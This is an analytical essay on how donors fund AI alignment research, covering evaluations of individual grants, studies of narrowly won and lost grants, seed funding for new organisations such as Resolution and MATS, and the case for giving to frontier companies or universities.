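Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent. In the table, 11 of the 23 grants (48 per cent) met or exceeded expectations, and these received 41 per cent of the money. Leaving out the six grants with very little information raises the rate to 65 per cent. Those six were larger on average than the rest ($48,000 compared with $30,000), so the outcome of more than a third of the money is unknown. Sempere followed up some of the grantees who were hard to find online, and some seemed to have produced work but left it unpublished or published it somewhere obscure.

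Even if the 17 grants that Sempere could judge were a random sample of all the fund's grants, the true success rate could be from about 41 to 83 per cent. The sample also includes a community centre in Moscow and a series of educational videos. Individuals did better than organisations, but the sample had too few organisations for a useful comparison.

A success rate is also weak evidence of whether the fund took the right amount of risk. Sempere was disappointed by the rate but thought it might be about right for a funder seeking rare big successes. One reader thought it was so high that the fund must be avoiding risk. The categories can't settle this, because a grant that slightly exceeded modest expectations counts the same as one that changed the field.

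It is hardest to establish what the grantees would have done without the money. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about alignment. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the following two years averaged 107,000. But he also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, and might have made some of the videos anyway. Sempere adds that the videos' value depends on whether they lead people to become researchers or donors, which nobody had measured.

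Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do were clearly more successful. That suggests choosing people who have first proved their ability through unpaid work. But this favours people who can afford to work unpaid, and one of the main reasons for funding individuals is to reach those whom employers overlook.

#### Why failures are hard to find

In the fund's own reports, its managers mostly explain why they made a grant and write much less about its results. They also showed each report to the grantee before publishing it. Jonas Vollmer, who then ran EA Funds, said in 2020 that some of the April 2019 grants had not been good, but would not name them for fear of harming the recipients. Sempere kept most of the individual assessments private for similar reasons.

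This is considerate, and publishing the names of people whose research failed would discourage others from taking risks. But it means the public record identifies the people whose grants succeeded and few of those whose grants failed. A funder could avoid the problem by publishing the total number of successes and failures for each type of grant. In 2023 the managers said informal checks suggested that retraining grants were often useful, and that they were preparing a fuller evaluation with outside help.

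#### Three cases

Alex Turner, who studies when AI systems would seek power, is the sort of grantee that supporters of individual funding have in mind. The fund gave him $30,000 in 2020 and similar sums in each of the next two years. In 2023 it gave $115,411 to a team he led and approved another $220,000 for a year of his own research. Habryka, who recommended the last grant, disagreed with most of the directions Turner had chosen, but thought the grants to him were probably among the fund's best in recent years, partly because the work had shown Habryka that he was at least partly wrong. An employer with Habryka's views might have told Turner to work on something else. Habryka was judging his own grantee, but his praise is more credible because he had expected to be unimpressed.

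Joe Collman's case is less clear. In *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), the manager Adam Gleave explains why the fund gave Collman $35,000, after grants in 2019 and 2020. Collman was studying "debate", in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. He had found a new problem with the method and had an idea for improving it, but Gleave could not fully assess the idea without a detailed write-up. Gleave gave him the benefit of the doubt because the research was risky, but intended to put more weight on concrete output next time. That puts pressure on Collman to produce something visible, though it is hard to see how else a funder could tell a promising idea from a mistaken one.

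The same report includes a $10,000 grant that the fund awarded to Dan Hendrycks but he never took. It was for a competition to find better ways of measuring a population's happiness, which the fund manager Evan Hubinger thought might one day help with aligning AI systems. Hubinger found the case for the project weak but trusted Hendrycks's record. The fund lost only the time spent on the decision, and this example doesn't show how often people take a stipend and achieve little.

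### What the managers disagreed about

In the 2020 discussion, the managers agreed that short grants to individuals were useful but disagreed about whether people should work alone for years. Gleave thought it was hard to do great work independently. He wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant, because organisations provide structure and mentors. He also worried that independent researchers would struggle to return to a conventional career.

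But he made one of the better arguments for short grants. Employers avoid unusual candidates because dismissing people is bad for morale and trial periods take up supervisors' time. A grant lets these candidates build a portfolio, which makes hiring them less risky. He thought most AI safety organisations could grow by only 10 to 30 per cent a year while still training new staff properly. At that rate, an organisation of 20 can take on two to six more people a year, however many good candidates apply.

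Asya Bergal was more enthusiastic about independent work, partly because there were so few jobs. When hundreds of people compete for a handful of posts, a rejection is weak evidence that someone could not have done well. Gleave agreed about the competition, but thought it was better to help organisations grow faster. He expected their growth to outpace the supply of new people within three to seven years, which would have reduced the need for individual grants between late 2023 and late 2027.

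A commenter replied that the founders of the first AI safety organisations had managed without mentors, and that an organisation is only a "crystalized collaboration of previously independent researchers". The founders' example shows that isolated researchers can succeed, but people remember them because they did, and a funder cannot learn from their example how many others tried and gave up. Singh and Fleming's results for unaffiliated inventors, and Waldinger's for doctoral students, support Gleave's view that beginners lose most by working alone.

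The other main argument for independent work is that it frees researchers from employers. Some of the managers worried about the incentives in established organisations, especially universities, where researchers may choose topics that are easy to publish. Habryka thought individuals or tiny teams could do much of the research, because the field needed many people to explore different directions and they could share their findings on online forums.

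Yet when someone asked how he would spend $1 billion, he first suggested giving about 20 of the best people at least $10 million each, so that they could "build an exoskeleton around them" and get more done. Although he strongly supported individual grants, he thought that if money was plentiful, the best researchers should direct organisations of their own rather than work alone.

#### Living on short grants

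The person who raised the subject in 2020 feared that one grant would not be enough, and that grantees would go back to safer work at universities or established organisations when it ran out. Habryka shared the worry and said the fund had not found a good solution. The fund sometimes passed applications on to other funders, but had no regular way of helping grantees find further funding.

The problem became worse after FTX failed in November 2022. The fund raised its bar, and in 2023 it put on hold about 40 per cent of the grants it would otherwise have made. One applicant that year emailed twice over four months without a reply, and a manager later apologised.

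Longer grants would make independent researchers more secure, but a fixed budget would then fund fewer first grants. A cheaper improvement would be to promise a renewal decision two months before the money runs out. The grantee would know when to start looking for a job, and the funder would pay nothing more unless it renewed the grant.

### Does a first grant launch a career?

Funders often justify small grants to newcomers by pointing to recipients who went on to successful careers. These cases are hard to interpret because funders select promising people, who might have succeeded without the grant. Two studies of young academics therefore compared people who narrowly won a grant with people who narrowly missed one.

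*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares the lowest-ranked winners with the highest-ranked losers in a Dutch programme that offers recent doctoral graduates grants of €250,000. The Matthew effect is the idea that early success leads to later success, whatever the person's merits.

| Later outcome | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for the programme's mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
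| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Were full professors by 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the winners also received about €180,000 more from later grants. But Bol and colleagues found no sign that winning led people to publish more papers or to be cited more often.

Part of the gap arose because losers stopped applying, even though they had not left academia or the country. About 44 per cent of the winners who applied for the mid-career grant got it, compared with 25 per cent of the losers who applied. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and succeeded at their usual rate, about 15 per cent of them would have won instead of 10 per cent, closing nearly a third of the gap. Much of the rest may be due to reviewers favouring people who already had a grant, although the first grant may also have given winners time to write better proposals.

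Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, found what looks like the opposite. They examined scientists who had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years and whose R01 applications fell just above or below the funding line between 1990 and 2005. Among those who stayed in the NIH system, scientists who narrowly missed funding published as many papers over the next ten years as those who narrowly won it, and their papers were more often highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1 per cent of their papers were in the top 5 per cent by citations, compared with 13.3 per cent of the winners'.

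The losers did better even after Wang and colleagues accounted for the possibility that the weaker ones had given up. One narrow loss raised a scientist's chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system by about 12.6 percentage points, so the researchers removed enough winners to make the two groups' dropout rates equal, choosing those with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall. Changes of topic, university or collaborators did not explain the difference either. Wang and colleagues conclude that failure probably taught people something or made them work harder, though they could not identify how.

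A funder should care about everyone who applied, including those who left. Suppose each group has 100 people and those who stay publish ten papers each. If all the winners stay, they produce 1,000 papers, of which 133 are highly cited. If 11 per cent fewer losers stay, as in the year after the decision, they produce about 890 papers, of which 143 are highly cited. The losers' advantage falls from 21 per cent among those who stay to about 8 per cent among everyone who applied. This assumes the two groups differ only in these ways. The result is surprising for people who were refused a grant averaging $1.3 million, but it gives funders little reason to refuse more applicants.

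The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. In both, narrowly winning a grant did not lead to better-cited research, and narrowly losing one made people less likely to compete for later grants. They differ most clearly on money. The Dutch losers fell further behind each year, while the American losers received only $270,000 less from the NIH over the first five years and caught up in the next five. The Americans were already leading research projects and could apply again. The Dutch applicants had only recently finished their doctorates, so reviewers of later grants may have relied more on whether they had won the first one.

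Independent alignment researchers are more like the Dutch applicants, with short records and few funders to try. A first grant probably helps them get another grant or a job. But it may help partly as a credential, in which case the grantee may be getting a grant or job that would have gone to someone else. When a former grantee joins a respected organisation, the funder cannot assume that the field has gained a researcher, because the organisation might otherwise have hired someone equally good.

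A first alignment grant could achieve more than either study suggests. Most of the unsuccessful applicants in both studies carried on with research, paid for by a university or another grant, but a software engineer who fails to get a stipend may never work on alignment at all. If so, the grant's main effect would be on whether the person enters the field, which comparisons among established academics cannot measure.

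The Long-Term Future Fund's scores could provide a better test. When the fund raised its bar at the end of 2022, its managers estimated that 28 per cent of the grants they had made earlier that year would no longer have qualified. Some applicants were therefore funded in the spring while others with about the same score were refused in the winter. An evaluator with access to the scores could count how many people in each group were working on alignment three years later, and ask researchers who did not know who had been funded to judge each group's work. The comparison would be imperfect because the collapse of FTX, which prompted the change, also made other money scarcer. But because the winter applicants would have had fewer alternatives, the comparison would be closer to one between a grant and no grant.

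## Founding and growing alignment organisations

Many people who would not leave a job for a six-month stipend would leave it for another job. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn (2023) called independent research "a band-aid to a much bigger problem". He argued that people with families or established careers rarely take the risk of working alone, and that existing organisations were growing too slowly to hire them. He had recently founded Apollo Research and admitted that this biased him.

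He assumes that new organisations can hire people whom stipends don't reach, supervise them and share costs among them. Funders who expect a large increase in funding also argue that only organisations can absorb it.

### What an employer can do that a stipend cannot

Hobbhahn guessed that two to 20 times as many people could contribute as there were places for them. The lower figure counts people who would be useful within a month of starting, and the higher one also includes those who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor. His estimate was informal, based on the applications Apollo received and the people he saw other organisations and training programmes reject.

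Such impressions can exaggerate the surplus, because the same people apply everywhere. Suppose 100 good candidates each apply to eight employers, and each employer has five jobs. Every employer sees 20 good candidates for each of its jobs, but across all eight there are only 2.5 candidates per job.

By September 2026, Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, saw the opposite problem. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a shortage of people to work on promising projects. Both accounts could be right if the field has many beginners but few people who can lead research. New organisations would then struggle to supervise the people they hired.

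Hobbhahn replied that every senior researcher started as a junior one, and that many newcomers had managed people elsewhere or had good research instincts. He added that a new group could spend its first year repeating or extending other people's work while its members learned. This is the weakest part of his argument, because a group of newcomers may have nobody who can tell them that an idea has already failed. In Waldinger's study of German universities, doctoral students suffered when strong mathematicians left.

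He also wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years, in a passage he labelled speculative. If it had 300 people at the time, the middle of his range, it would have needed 2,700 more within two years. Existing organisations growing by 30 per cent a year, the fastest rate Adam Gleave thought compatible with good training, would have added about 200. Employing the other 2,500 in groups of ten would have required 250 new organisations. His argument is a good reason to start more organisations, but new organisations could not have met that target.

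Funding a new group costs more per person than paying stipends. Hobbhahn proposed a "starter package" for groups of up to five, worth $100,000 to $300,000 a person for about a year, including salary, computing and an office. In the middle of that range, five people cost $1 million, as much as ten stipends of $100,000. To justify the extra cost, the group has to get twice as much done per person or employ people who would otherwise do no alignment work.

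Hobbhahn relied mainly on the second possibility. He thought that many of the people a new organisation would hire could not otherwise contribute to alignment, and that some would instead help technology companies make AI more capable. Hiring an engineer away from that work gives the field all of the engineer's alignment work, while hiring someone who already has an alignment grant adds only the improvement in that person's work. A donor can ask a new organisation whom it expects to hire and what those people are doing now.

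Funders can also give large sums to organisations without making many decisions. Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution, a new alignment nonprofit, is more than four times the total the Long-Term Future Fund gave away in nine years. At that fund's average grant of $43,000, distributing the same amount would take about 3,700 grants.

### Funds for people who want to start something

In August 2026, EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund on the premise that organisations are now scarcer than money. The fund argues that the field has many courses and fellowships for training people but few ways to help them start organisations. Someone with a safe job may also decide against founding one if it means spending months raising money for an idea that might fail. Whether a pilot happens often depends on a first grant of $25,000, and many large funders do not make grants that small.

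A month later, Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety organisations. The table combines the new fund's limits with the stages described in Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Programme | Size of grant | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Typically below $150,000, rarely above $300,000 | A new project by an individual or organisation |
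| Tailwind, pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | Developing an idea and building a team over 9 to 18 months |
| Tailwind, seed | $2 million to $20 million | Launching and growing an organisation over 18 to 36 months |
| Tailwind, scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Establishing or expanding an organisation with a very strong team or record |

A group could in principle go through every stage, but the money is heavily concentrated in the later ones. The Transformative AI Fund began with about $1 million, enough for 40 grants of $25,000 or six of $150,000. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone across technical safety, security and training, and expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Its grant to Resolution and a recommended $70 million for Redwood total $230 million. Technical safety will therefore probably receive more in 2026 than the $280 million it would get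 if its share of Coefficient's giving stayed at the 2025 level.

Both funders want to build organisations before the expected wave of donations from AI wealth arrives. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. This is reasonable, but if the new donors arrive late or prefer other causes, organisations that expanded in expectation of their donations will have staff they cannot pay.

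Tailwind advises would-be founders to talk first to people already working on the problem, and it will consider paying for a new team inside an existing group instead of a new organisation. People can apply for pre-seed money before they set up a legal entity, and for the next stage of funding as soon as the work is going well, even after three months. Being able to move on this early helps a team with an early success, but it may draw founders towards ideas that can show progress in three months.

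Coefficient has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after its first conversation with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. Speed matters to someone deciding whether to leave a job, but fewer checks make it easier for one enthusiastic grantmaker to make an expensive mistake.

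### What first grants did for small companies

The best evidence on grants to new organisations comes from studies of businesses. The US Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) gives small firms a Phase 1 grant to test an idea, and winners can then apply for a larger Phase 2 grant. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014) studied the Department of Energy's version, which paid up to $150,000 for nine months in Phase 1 and $1 million over two years in Phase 2.

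Officials ranked about ten applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win. A separate office then set the number of awards, which averaged 1.7. Howell compared the firms ranked just above and just below the cutoff. A Phase 1 grant raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52 to 63 per cent. For every 100 grants, nine more firms attracted venture capital, at about $1.7 million in grants per additional firm.

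Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy’s Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, used census and patent records to measure further effects.

| Outcome | Effect of Phase 1 ($150,000) | Effect of Phase 2 ($1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by citations | +250% | +100% |
| Employees | +19% | No clear effect |
| Payroll | +29% | No clear effect |
| Revenue | +15% | No clear effect |
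| Average wage | +11% | No clear effect |

After allowing for the different averages in the two groups, Phase 1 produced roughly ten times as many citation-weighted patents per dollar as Phase 2. Young firms gained most, and the effect on patents shrank by 20 per cent with each SBIR award a firm had already won. Howell recommended moving money from Phase 2 to more Phase 1 grants, and from regular winners to first-time applicants.

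The Phase 2 estimates come from a weaker comparison. Each competition had too few Phase 2 applicants to compare firms just above and below the cutoff, so Howell compared all the winners with all the losers. If the winners were better firms to begin with, this would overstate Phase 2's effect, so that bias cannot explain the disappointing result.

A more serious problem, which Howell reports in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, is that almost 40 per cent of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and a disproportionate number of these had raised venture capital. The rules excluded firms that changed their business strategy or were more than half owned by investors. Phase 2 therefore went largely to firms that investors had passed over. Alignment nonprofits usually cannot turn to venture capital instead, so the most successful ones will be among those applying for a larger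 second grant. Howell's results are good evidence for making small first grants, but they are much weaker evidence against making large ones later.

#### Why the first grant helped

Howell concluded that the grants attracted investors by paying for a prototype or test that investors could judge for themselves. Oscilla Power, which makes devices to capture energy from ocean waves, won a grant for such tests in May 2011 and raised $1.6 million from investors that November. Investors would have learned little from the award itself, because the officials' rankings did not predict which firms would succeed. Nearly all of the 30 or so venture capitalists Howell interviewed agreed that they learned nothing from the awards.

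The equivalent in alignment would be a pilot experiment that a larger funder can examine. Like paying for risky work in stages, this suits monitoring software better than theoretical research.

An Italian study with the same design as Howell's found no effect, according to the slides *The causal effects of R&D grants*. Howell says that study covered large firms in northern Italy, which may explain the difference, since grants helped young and small firms most in her own data.

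#### Open calls and specified topics

A funder also has to decide whether to specify what it wants. Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Opening up Military Innovation*, compared two kinds of US Air Force competition that ran side by side from 2018. Conventional topics asked for a particular product, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. Open topics let firms propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Three evaluators scored each proposal, and the budget set the cutoff, so the researchers could again compare firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost. They focused on 2,283 firms that had never won an SBIR award.

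Winning an open award raised a firm's chance of later getting a military contract outside the programme by 11.4 percentage points, of raising venture capital by 12 points, and of getting a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these outcomes, although they paid about $150,000 over nine months, compared with $50,000 over three months for open awards. Winning a conventional award did make a firm more likely to win further SBIR awards. Some companies, known as "SBIR mills", rely on such awards and sell little.

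Open topics attracted younger firms, but that does not fully explain their success. Open topics also succeeded with firms that had previously applied to conventional topics, and among conventional topics, the less specific ones led to more patents. Howell and colleagues think firms knew about useful technologies that the Air Force had not considered.

This is a reason to be careful with Kim's proposal that specialists write detailed plans for others to carry out. The Transformative AI Fund accepts any idea within its field, and Tailwind publishes a list of initiatives but invites founders to propose better ones. However, the open awards encouraged firms to adapt products they were already developing for private customers, and few alignment groups have such a product. A funder can also name a problem without dictating the solution. The Energy Department held competitions on subjects as broad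 as solar-powered desalination, and its first grants worked well.

#### Charities have no investors waiting

Once a company has a working prototype, investors may pay for its growth because they expect a profit. A nonprofit must find another donor, who will get no financial return. Customers also give a company some independent evidence of whether its product is useful, while a nonprofit can survive for years because one funder thinks well of it.

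Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, studied 5,071 applications to a British programme that gave lottery money to charities, with an average grant of about £150,000. They compared how the incomes of successful and unsuccessful applicants changed after the decision, then repeated the comparison for charities whose scores fell in the range where a committee accepted some applications and rejected others.

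Winning a grant raised annual income by about 50 per cent for charities with incomes of £10,000 to £100,000, and by about 20 per cent for those between £100,000 and £1 million. There was no clear effect on the income of larger charities, perhaps because the grants were small relative to their budgets. Small charities that won grants may also have been more likely to survive, but the evidence for this is only suggestive.

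The grants did not displace other income, but it is less clear whether they attracted more. Over five years, each £1 awarded raised a small charity's total income by about £1. For medium-sized charities, the estimate was £1.64 among all applicants and £1.11 among those with similar scores, neither of which is statistically distinguishable from £1. Donors should therefore not expect a first grant to an alignment nonprofit to attract other donors as reliably as the energy grants attracted investors.

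### Alignment organisations that grew, shrank or closed

Supporters of seed grants often point to ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme that trains people for alignment research. Hazell quotes Alexander Berger as saying that Coefficient gave the programme a first grant of $250,000 in 2019, when it was some students' side project. The first MATS cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 people, and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

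MATS admits 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, so many of its alumni would probably have found work in the field anyway. If 60 of every 100 would have done so, the programme added 20 people to the field for each cohort of 100, not 80. That could still be an excellent return. But Berger chose MATS as an example of a grantee that did not look important at first, and a funder would need to know how many similar grants achieved little. If one in 20 grants of $250,000 produces a programme as successful as MATS, the initial grants cost $5 million per success, excluding the larger sums that followed.

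People who complete the training also need employers. In 2023 Hobbhahn knew graduates of the programme who were struggling to find full-time work, although he thought they deserved to be hired. The later figure of 80 per cent suggests that finding work has become easier. Some alumni now work on safety at the largest AI companies.

Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, began at a much larger scale, with a $160M grant from Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) describes it as a nonprofit established in June 2026, and it had the grant by early July. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution plans to use AI systems for much of the reasoning in mathematical work on alignment, and to pay well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer. It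 hopes either to make alignment more certain or to find the obstacles that make it hard, so a well-supported negative result would count as progress.

Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on both successful hiring and computing needs. This protects Coefficient if Resolution cannot find enough good people. Hiring shows that an organisation can spend money, but not that its research is worth expanding. It will take years to judge whether the grant was wise, and its size is not evidence that the organisational model has succeeded.

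Early judgements of an organisation can be misleading, as Redwood shows. It tried to grow quickly but by 2023 had decided to shrink, and someone judging it by headcount that year would have judged it a failure. Hobbhahn nevertheless considered it mostly a success, because it had at least produced talented researchers. Coefficient's staff have since recommended more than $70 million for it over two years, citing its work on keeping untrusted AI systems under control. This recovery does not establish that the early expansion was worthwhile, since a smaller Redwood might have reached the same ideas with less money.

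The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which began studying existential risks in 2005, closed in April 2024. According to the institute's own account, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, its host faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020 and later declined to renew its staff's contracts, a problem that more donations could not have solved.

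AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field, ran short of money. EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* records that it had received $425,000 from three funders by July 2022 and closed a year later. According to *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, one person could have paid for another year but hesitated because the Long-Term Future Fund had not yet decided on the group's application. The fund was itself short of money, but the potential donor assumed that it had plenty and must therefore have doubts about the organisation.

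OpenAI's change of course had the greatest consequences. Hobbhahn noted that it received a large early grant from Coefficient and later became one of the main developers of the systems that alignment researchers worry about. He thought funders could prevent this from happening again by choosing leaders with a record of caring about safety. He added that an organisation with less than about $50 million could not train models close to the frontier anyway. Resolution has more than three times that amount, though it plans no large training runs. A funder making grants of this size could include a term in the agreement that limits large training runs.

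### Scarce founders and a dominant funder

Money cannot create founders directly, so Coefficient Giving is also looking for them. Its *Project Tailwind* describes a network of talent scouts and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. The funder thinks many employees of frontier companies could achieve more by starting their own projects. Hobbhahn believed that plenty of people would join a new organisation if someone else committed to leading it. *Introducing 11 New AI Safety Organizations* offers some support for this, but it covers a single pilot programme for founders, and the number of new organisations does not show whether they are good.

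The best potential founders may also be good researchers, and running an organisation leaves little time for research. Suppose a researcher produces four useful results a year working alone but only one while directing a group. If joining the group raises each employee's output by half a result a year, the group needs six employees to make up for the director's three lost results. If the employees would otherwise have done no alignment work and each produces two results a year, two employees are enough. A new team inside an existing organisation avoids much of this loss, because someone else already handles payroll, fundraising and legal work.

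Dependence on one funder is harder to avoid. Coefficient is Resolution's only donor for now, though Resolution hopes to raise money from others once it has results. Some organisations already have several donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the supporters of one alignment nonprofit. Independent researchers who all rely on one fund are no safer than an organisation with a single funder, and they have no fundraising staff to look for alternatives. But when an organisation loses its funder, a whole team may break up at once.

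A funder can protect a team by giving it notice before funding ends and enough money to keep working while it looks for new donors. An organisation with 20 people, each costing $300,000 a year in total, spends $6 million a year, so it needs a reserve of $3 million to keep working for six months.

A reserve does less to stop an organisation from drifting towards whatever its funder likes. Hazell says that grantmakers sometimes cannot support work they think is good because their donors have firm preferences against it. He did not find this a serious problem at Coefficient, but he knew others who had found it much worse. A director with a payroll to meet will learn those preferences and plan to suit them, even without instructions. The Air Force's conventional awards are a warning, since they made firms better at winning further awards but had no measurable effect on new technology.

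Several donors with different views would weaken this pressure, provided they do not copy one another. The donor who hesitated over AI Safety Support was treating another funder's silence as a judgement. Funders could prevent such mistakes with very little effort by telling applicants whether a refusal or delay reflects doubts about the work or a shortage of money or staff, and by letting applicants share that reason with other donors.

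## Frontier companies and universities as recipients

Staff at frontier companies can study models before release, run experiments that need enormous computing power, and work beside the engineers who train those models. A donor can't easily buy these advantages for anyone else. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that outsiders often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. A company can also put a method that works straight into its products, whereas an outsider has to persuade the company to adopt it. These are good reasons to want alignment research at frontier companies, but the companies can survive without donors, unlike most alignment nonprofits, so a donor also has to ask what a gift would change.

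### What a gift to a company adds

Suppose a company plans to spend $100 million on alignment next year, and a donor gives it another $10 million for the same purpose. If the company still spends $100 million of its own money, total alignment spending rises to $110 million. If the total rises only to $102 million, the gift has added $2 million to alignment work and freed $8 million of the company's money for anything else, including making models more capable. Restricting the gift to alignment does not prevent this, because the company can move its own money.

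When a gift to a nonprofit displaces another donor's money, that money probably goes to another charity, but money displaced inside a frontier company may speed up the development that worries the donor. In this example, the gift would have no net benefit if each extra dollar spent on capabilities undid 25 cents' worth of alignment work.

Outsiders cannot see what a company would have spent without a gift, but they can compare the gift with the company's size. A gift of $10 million is less than 0.001% of Anthropic's valuation when it listed its shares. If such a company is neglecting a piece of alignment research, it probably lacks the staff or would rather use its computing power for something else, and a gift of that size would not change either.

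A donor who values access to a lab's models can instead pay outsiders to use that access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which four outside groups, including Apollo Research and METR, evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI could easily afford to pay these evaluators, but they have good reason to want someone else to pay their salaries.

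### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

The best-known donation to an AI developer was meant to gain influence as well as fund research. In March 2017 OpenAI, founded in 2015, was a nonprofit that worked mostly on advancing the state of the art in AI. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years, with no equity in return. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared oversight of its safety and governance work with one other member. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this broader arrangement.

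Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be far more influential than groups that worked only on reducing risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research. Open Philanthropy did not like grantees to depend on it, so it was reassured that OpenAI had other large sources of income, although this also meant that OpenAI could do without Open Philanthropy's money.

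In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman, an early critic, described the grant as buying a board seat. He argued that OpenAI diverted attention and resources from groups working directly on aligning superintelligence, and suspected that these groups would find it harder to raise money. That suspicion looks wrong, given how much funding for alignment has grown. A more serious objection is that the grant was unrestricted, so it could pay for capabilities research, which made up most of OpenAI's work.

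Open Philanthropy was right about OpenAI's importance, but it is much less clear that it gained lasting influence. Karnofsky, who left the board in 2021, later said that the seat had let Open Philanthropy help with governance at a crucial early time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), an investigation in *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI had since dissolved two of its safety teams and dropped safety from the most significant activities listed in its tax filings. These events suggest that whatever the grant achieved was not secure, but they don't prove that it failed, because nobody can observe how OpenAI would have developed without Karnofsky on its board.

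Personal ties make the decision harder to judge. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all this. It also planned to ask whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did, which is the right question for a donor buying influence. The donor should write down beforehand which decisions it hopes to change, because signs of influence are easy to find afterwards. Today, $30 million is unlikely to buy a board seat at a frontier company.

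### When a university should do the research, and when a company should

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) models which research suits universities and which suits companies. It assumes that an idea must pass through several stages and pays off only if every stage succeeds. At each stage, scientists can do practical work that may move the idea forward, or other work that interests them but won't advance it. A university lets them choose, while a company makes them do the practical work and has to pay them more because they value their freedom.

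Let R be a university scientist's wage, and let α be the chance that scientists prefer the practical work. Let z be the extra pay they would want if they were certain to be given work they liked less. If practical work succeeds with probability p and success is worth V, the average gain from employing one scientist is

University: αpV − R

Company: pV − R − (1 − α)z

The company does better when pV is greater than z. For example, suppose a university scientist costs $100,000, α is 0.75, p is 0.1 and z is $400,000. The company then has to pay $200,000.

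| Value of success | Average gain at a university | Average gain at a company |
|---|---|---|
| $1.6 million | $20,000 | −$40,000 |
| $3 million | $125,000 | $100,000 |
| $10 million | $650,000 | $800,000 |

Early success is worth little because so many later stages could still fail. At that point it is better to hire lower-paid scientists who sometimes work on other things than higher-paid ones who stick to the assigned task. Close to the final product, having everyone work on the task matters much more than wages. Aghion and colleagues prove that research should never move from a company back to a university at a later stage, even if the chance of success varies from stage to stage.

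They also show how a company can neglect a valuable idea that it owns. The company may put all its scientists on an application two stages from the market and none on a more basic project five stages away. The basic project could be worth more than the application if the scientists earned university wages, but lose money at company wages.

#### Do scientists accept less pay for freedom?

The model depends on scientists accepting lower pay in return for freedom. Scott Stern tested this in 2004 with postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers. He compared offers made to the same person because the most able scientists may be offered both more money and more freedom, which would hide the trade-off in comparisons between people. Offers that allowed people to pursue or publish their own research paid roughly 20 to 30 per cent less, and the pattern remained when Stern looked only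 at jobs outside universities.

If alignment researchers made the same trade, a donor with $10 million could employ 66 people at $150,000 each if they chose their own topics, or 50 at $200,000 each if they didn't. But Stern's estimate covers only people willing to consider both kinds of job. Aghion and colleagues point out that some scientists might not work for a company at any wage. Others may care little about freedom. The pay gap in alignment can also be far larger than 30 per cent. Dan Braun thought one independent researcher could earn more than ten times as much at a lab.

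#### What the model leaves out

The model fits alignment fairly well. The Stanford professor Ben Van Roy is working on a mathematical theory of how training produces misaligned systems, which is many steps from use, so it suits a university. Adding a tested monitor to a commercial model suits the company that runs it. OpenAI describes a similar division of labour and accepts that labs have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful research.

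However, the model measures success by the value of a product, and much of the value of alignment research goes to people who never pay for it. Suppose a way of detecting deception is worth $1 million to a company and $20 million to everyone else. With the numbers above, the company would lose money by working on it, although society would want it to. This is the strongest argument for paying a company. But the donor should buy a specified result, such as the public release of a safety tool, because a general gift leaves the company free to follow its own interests.

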